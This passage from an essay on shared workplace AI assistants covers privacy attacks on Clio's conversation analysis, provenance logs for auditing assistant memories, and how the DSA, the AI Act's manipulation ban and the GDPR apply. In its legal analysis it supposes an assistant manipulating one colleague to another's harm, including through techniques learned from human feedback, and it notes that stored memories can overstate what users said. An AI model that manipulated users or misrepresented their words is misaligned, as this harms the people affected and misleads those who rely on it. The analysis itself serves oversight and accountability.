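Researchers disagree about how well such tools protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic's auditors could not identify any users in the pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. They favour systems with formal privacy guarantees, such as URANIA. That seems right for data on relationships, because a colleague already knows much of what an attacker would need.

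### Provenance logs and who may read them

Anyone investigating a particular case needs to know what information the assistant was given. A provenance log records which stored entries the software put into the context for each reply, whose words they came from, and which versions of the model and instructions were in use. If an entry is a summary, the log also lists its sources.

Such a log shows that Ben's remark was available when Ana got her advice. It doesn't show that the remark affected the advice, but an experimenter can use it to rerun the request without the remark. The log should also link to Ben's own words where they still exist, because a stored note may overstate them, turning "Ben is tired of the schedule" into "Ben wants to leave". In one experiment described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently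 than the user had.

Logs are less useful when the software summarises a lot of text at once. The survey describes a system that treats everything the summarising model can see as a possible source of the memories it produces. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, compared with 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. An auditor tracing Ben's remark through whole-session summaries would find that almost any memory might have come from it.

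The survey proposes giving authorised auditors the complete record and everyone else a redacted view. For a shared assistant, even the redacted view is hard to design. Ana can't see Ben's entry without learning his secret. If the assistant notifies Ben that it has used his remark in a colleague's chat, he learns that somebody has been asking about him, and in a team of three he can guess who. Telling him every few months how many times the assistant has used his entries in total would reveal less.

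Administrators are a riskier choice because the employer has power over both people. Administrators already receive some overviews of how staff use AI. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announces reports on what work is happening and where. A report on which colleagues are drifting apart would be far more intrusive.

Outside researchers could run the paired tests on the provider's computers and take away only the totals. A regulator investigating a complaint would sometimes need the full log, including both people's entries. Deletions also have to apply to the log. According to the survey, the log can record that one entry depended on another without keeping the deleted text.

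### What European law requires in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on detecting harm from large online services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being and fundamental rights. Such risks could include damage to relationships, although the Commission doesn't list that separately.

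It is unsettled whether the duties cover private chats. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. A workplace assistant with a few thousand users is far below the threshold for designation.

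The act also gives researchers two ways to get data. Vetted researchers can request data they need to study systemic risks, which might include totals from private chats if the chat function falls within the risk assessment. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which excludes Ana's conversation about Ben.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers private assistants, whatever their size. It has applied since February 2025. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that a ninth banned practice took effect this December, but this doesn't change the ban on manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines set four conditions for the ban to apply: someone must market, deploy or use an AI system; the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; these must both substantially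 impair people's ability to make an informed decision and change what they decide; and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

Parts of this ban fit relationships well. It covers harm to "another person", so it can apply if the assistant manipulates Ana and Ben is harmed. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, and the Commission explicitly includes techniques that a system learns by exploiting human feedback in training. The ban binds employers that deploy an assistant as well as its provider (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

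But the Commission wants the ban read narrowly, and the ban excludes minor influence. If the assistant falsely told Ana that Ben was undermining her and she took him off the project, the ban could apply. If it accurately recommended Chloe because of Ben's secret, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because Ana's decision would be better informed even though Ben lost out. Two colleagues slowly growing apart would be a difficult case. The law firm Arthur Cox lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors that determine whether harm is significant, so many small nudges could in principle add up to significant harm. Someone would still have to prove that the nudges caused it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, but the ban doesn't give Ana or an outside researcher access to the evidence.

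Data-protection law also applies to private assistants. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's 2025 package to amend the regulation, which is still under negotiation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 member states agreed on a position that would make it easier to use personal data for AI training.

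The existing rights were designed for data that mostly concerns one person, but an entry such as "Ben would rather work under Chloe than Ana" concerns three. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same information can be personal data about several people, ruling that an examiner's comments concern both the candidate and the examiner. Ana can therefore ask for what the assistant has stored about her, but giving her a copy must not harm the rights of others, and this entry would expose Ben. The company could redact it, though even a redacted entry might identify him. If Ben asks the company to delete the entry and Ana wants it kept as evidence for a formal complaint, the GDPR has an exception to deletion for legal claims, but no procedure for the two of them to decide together.
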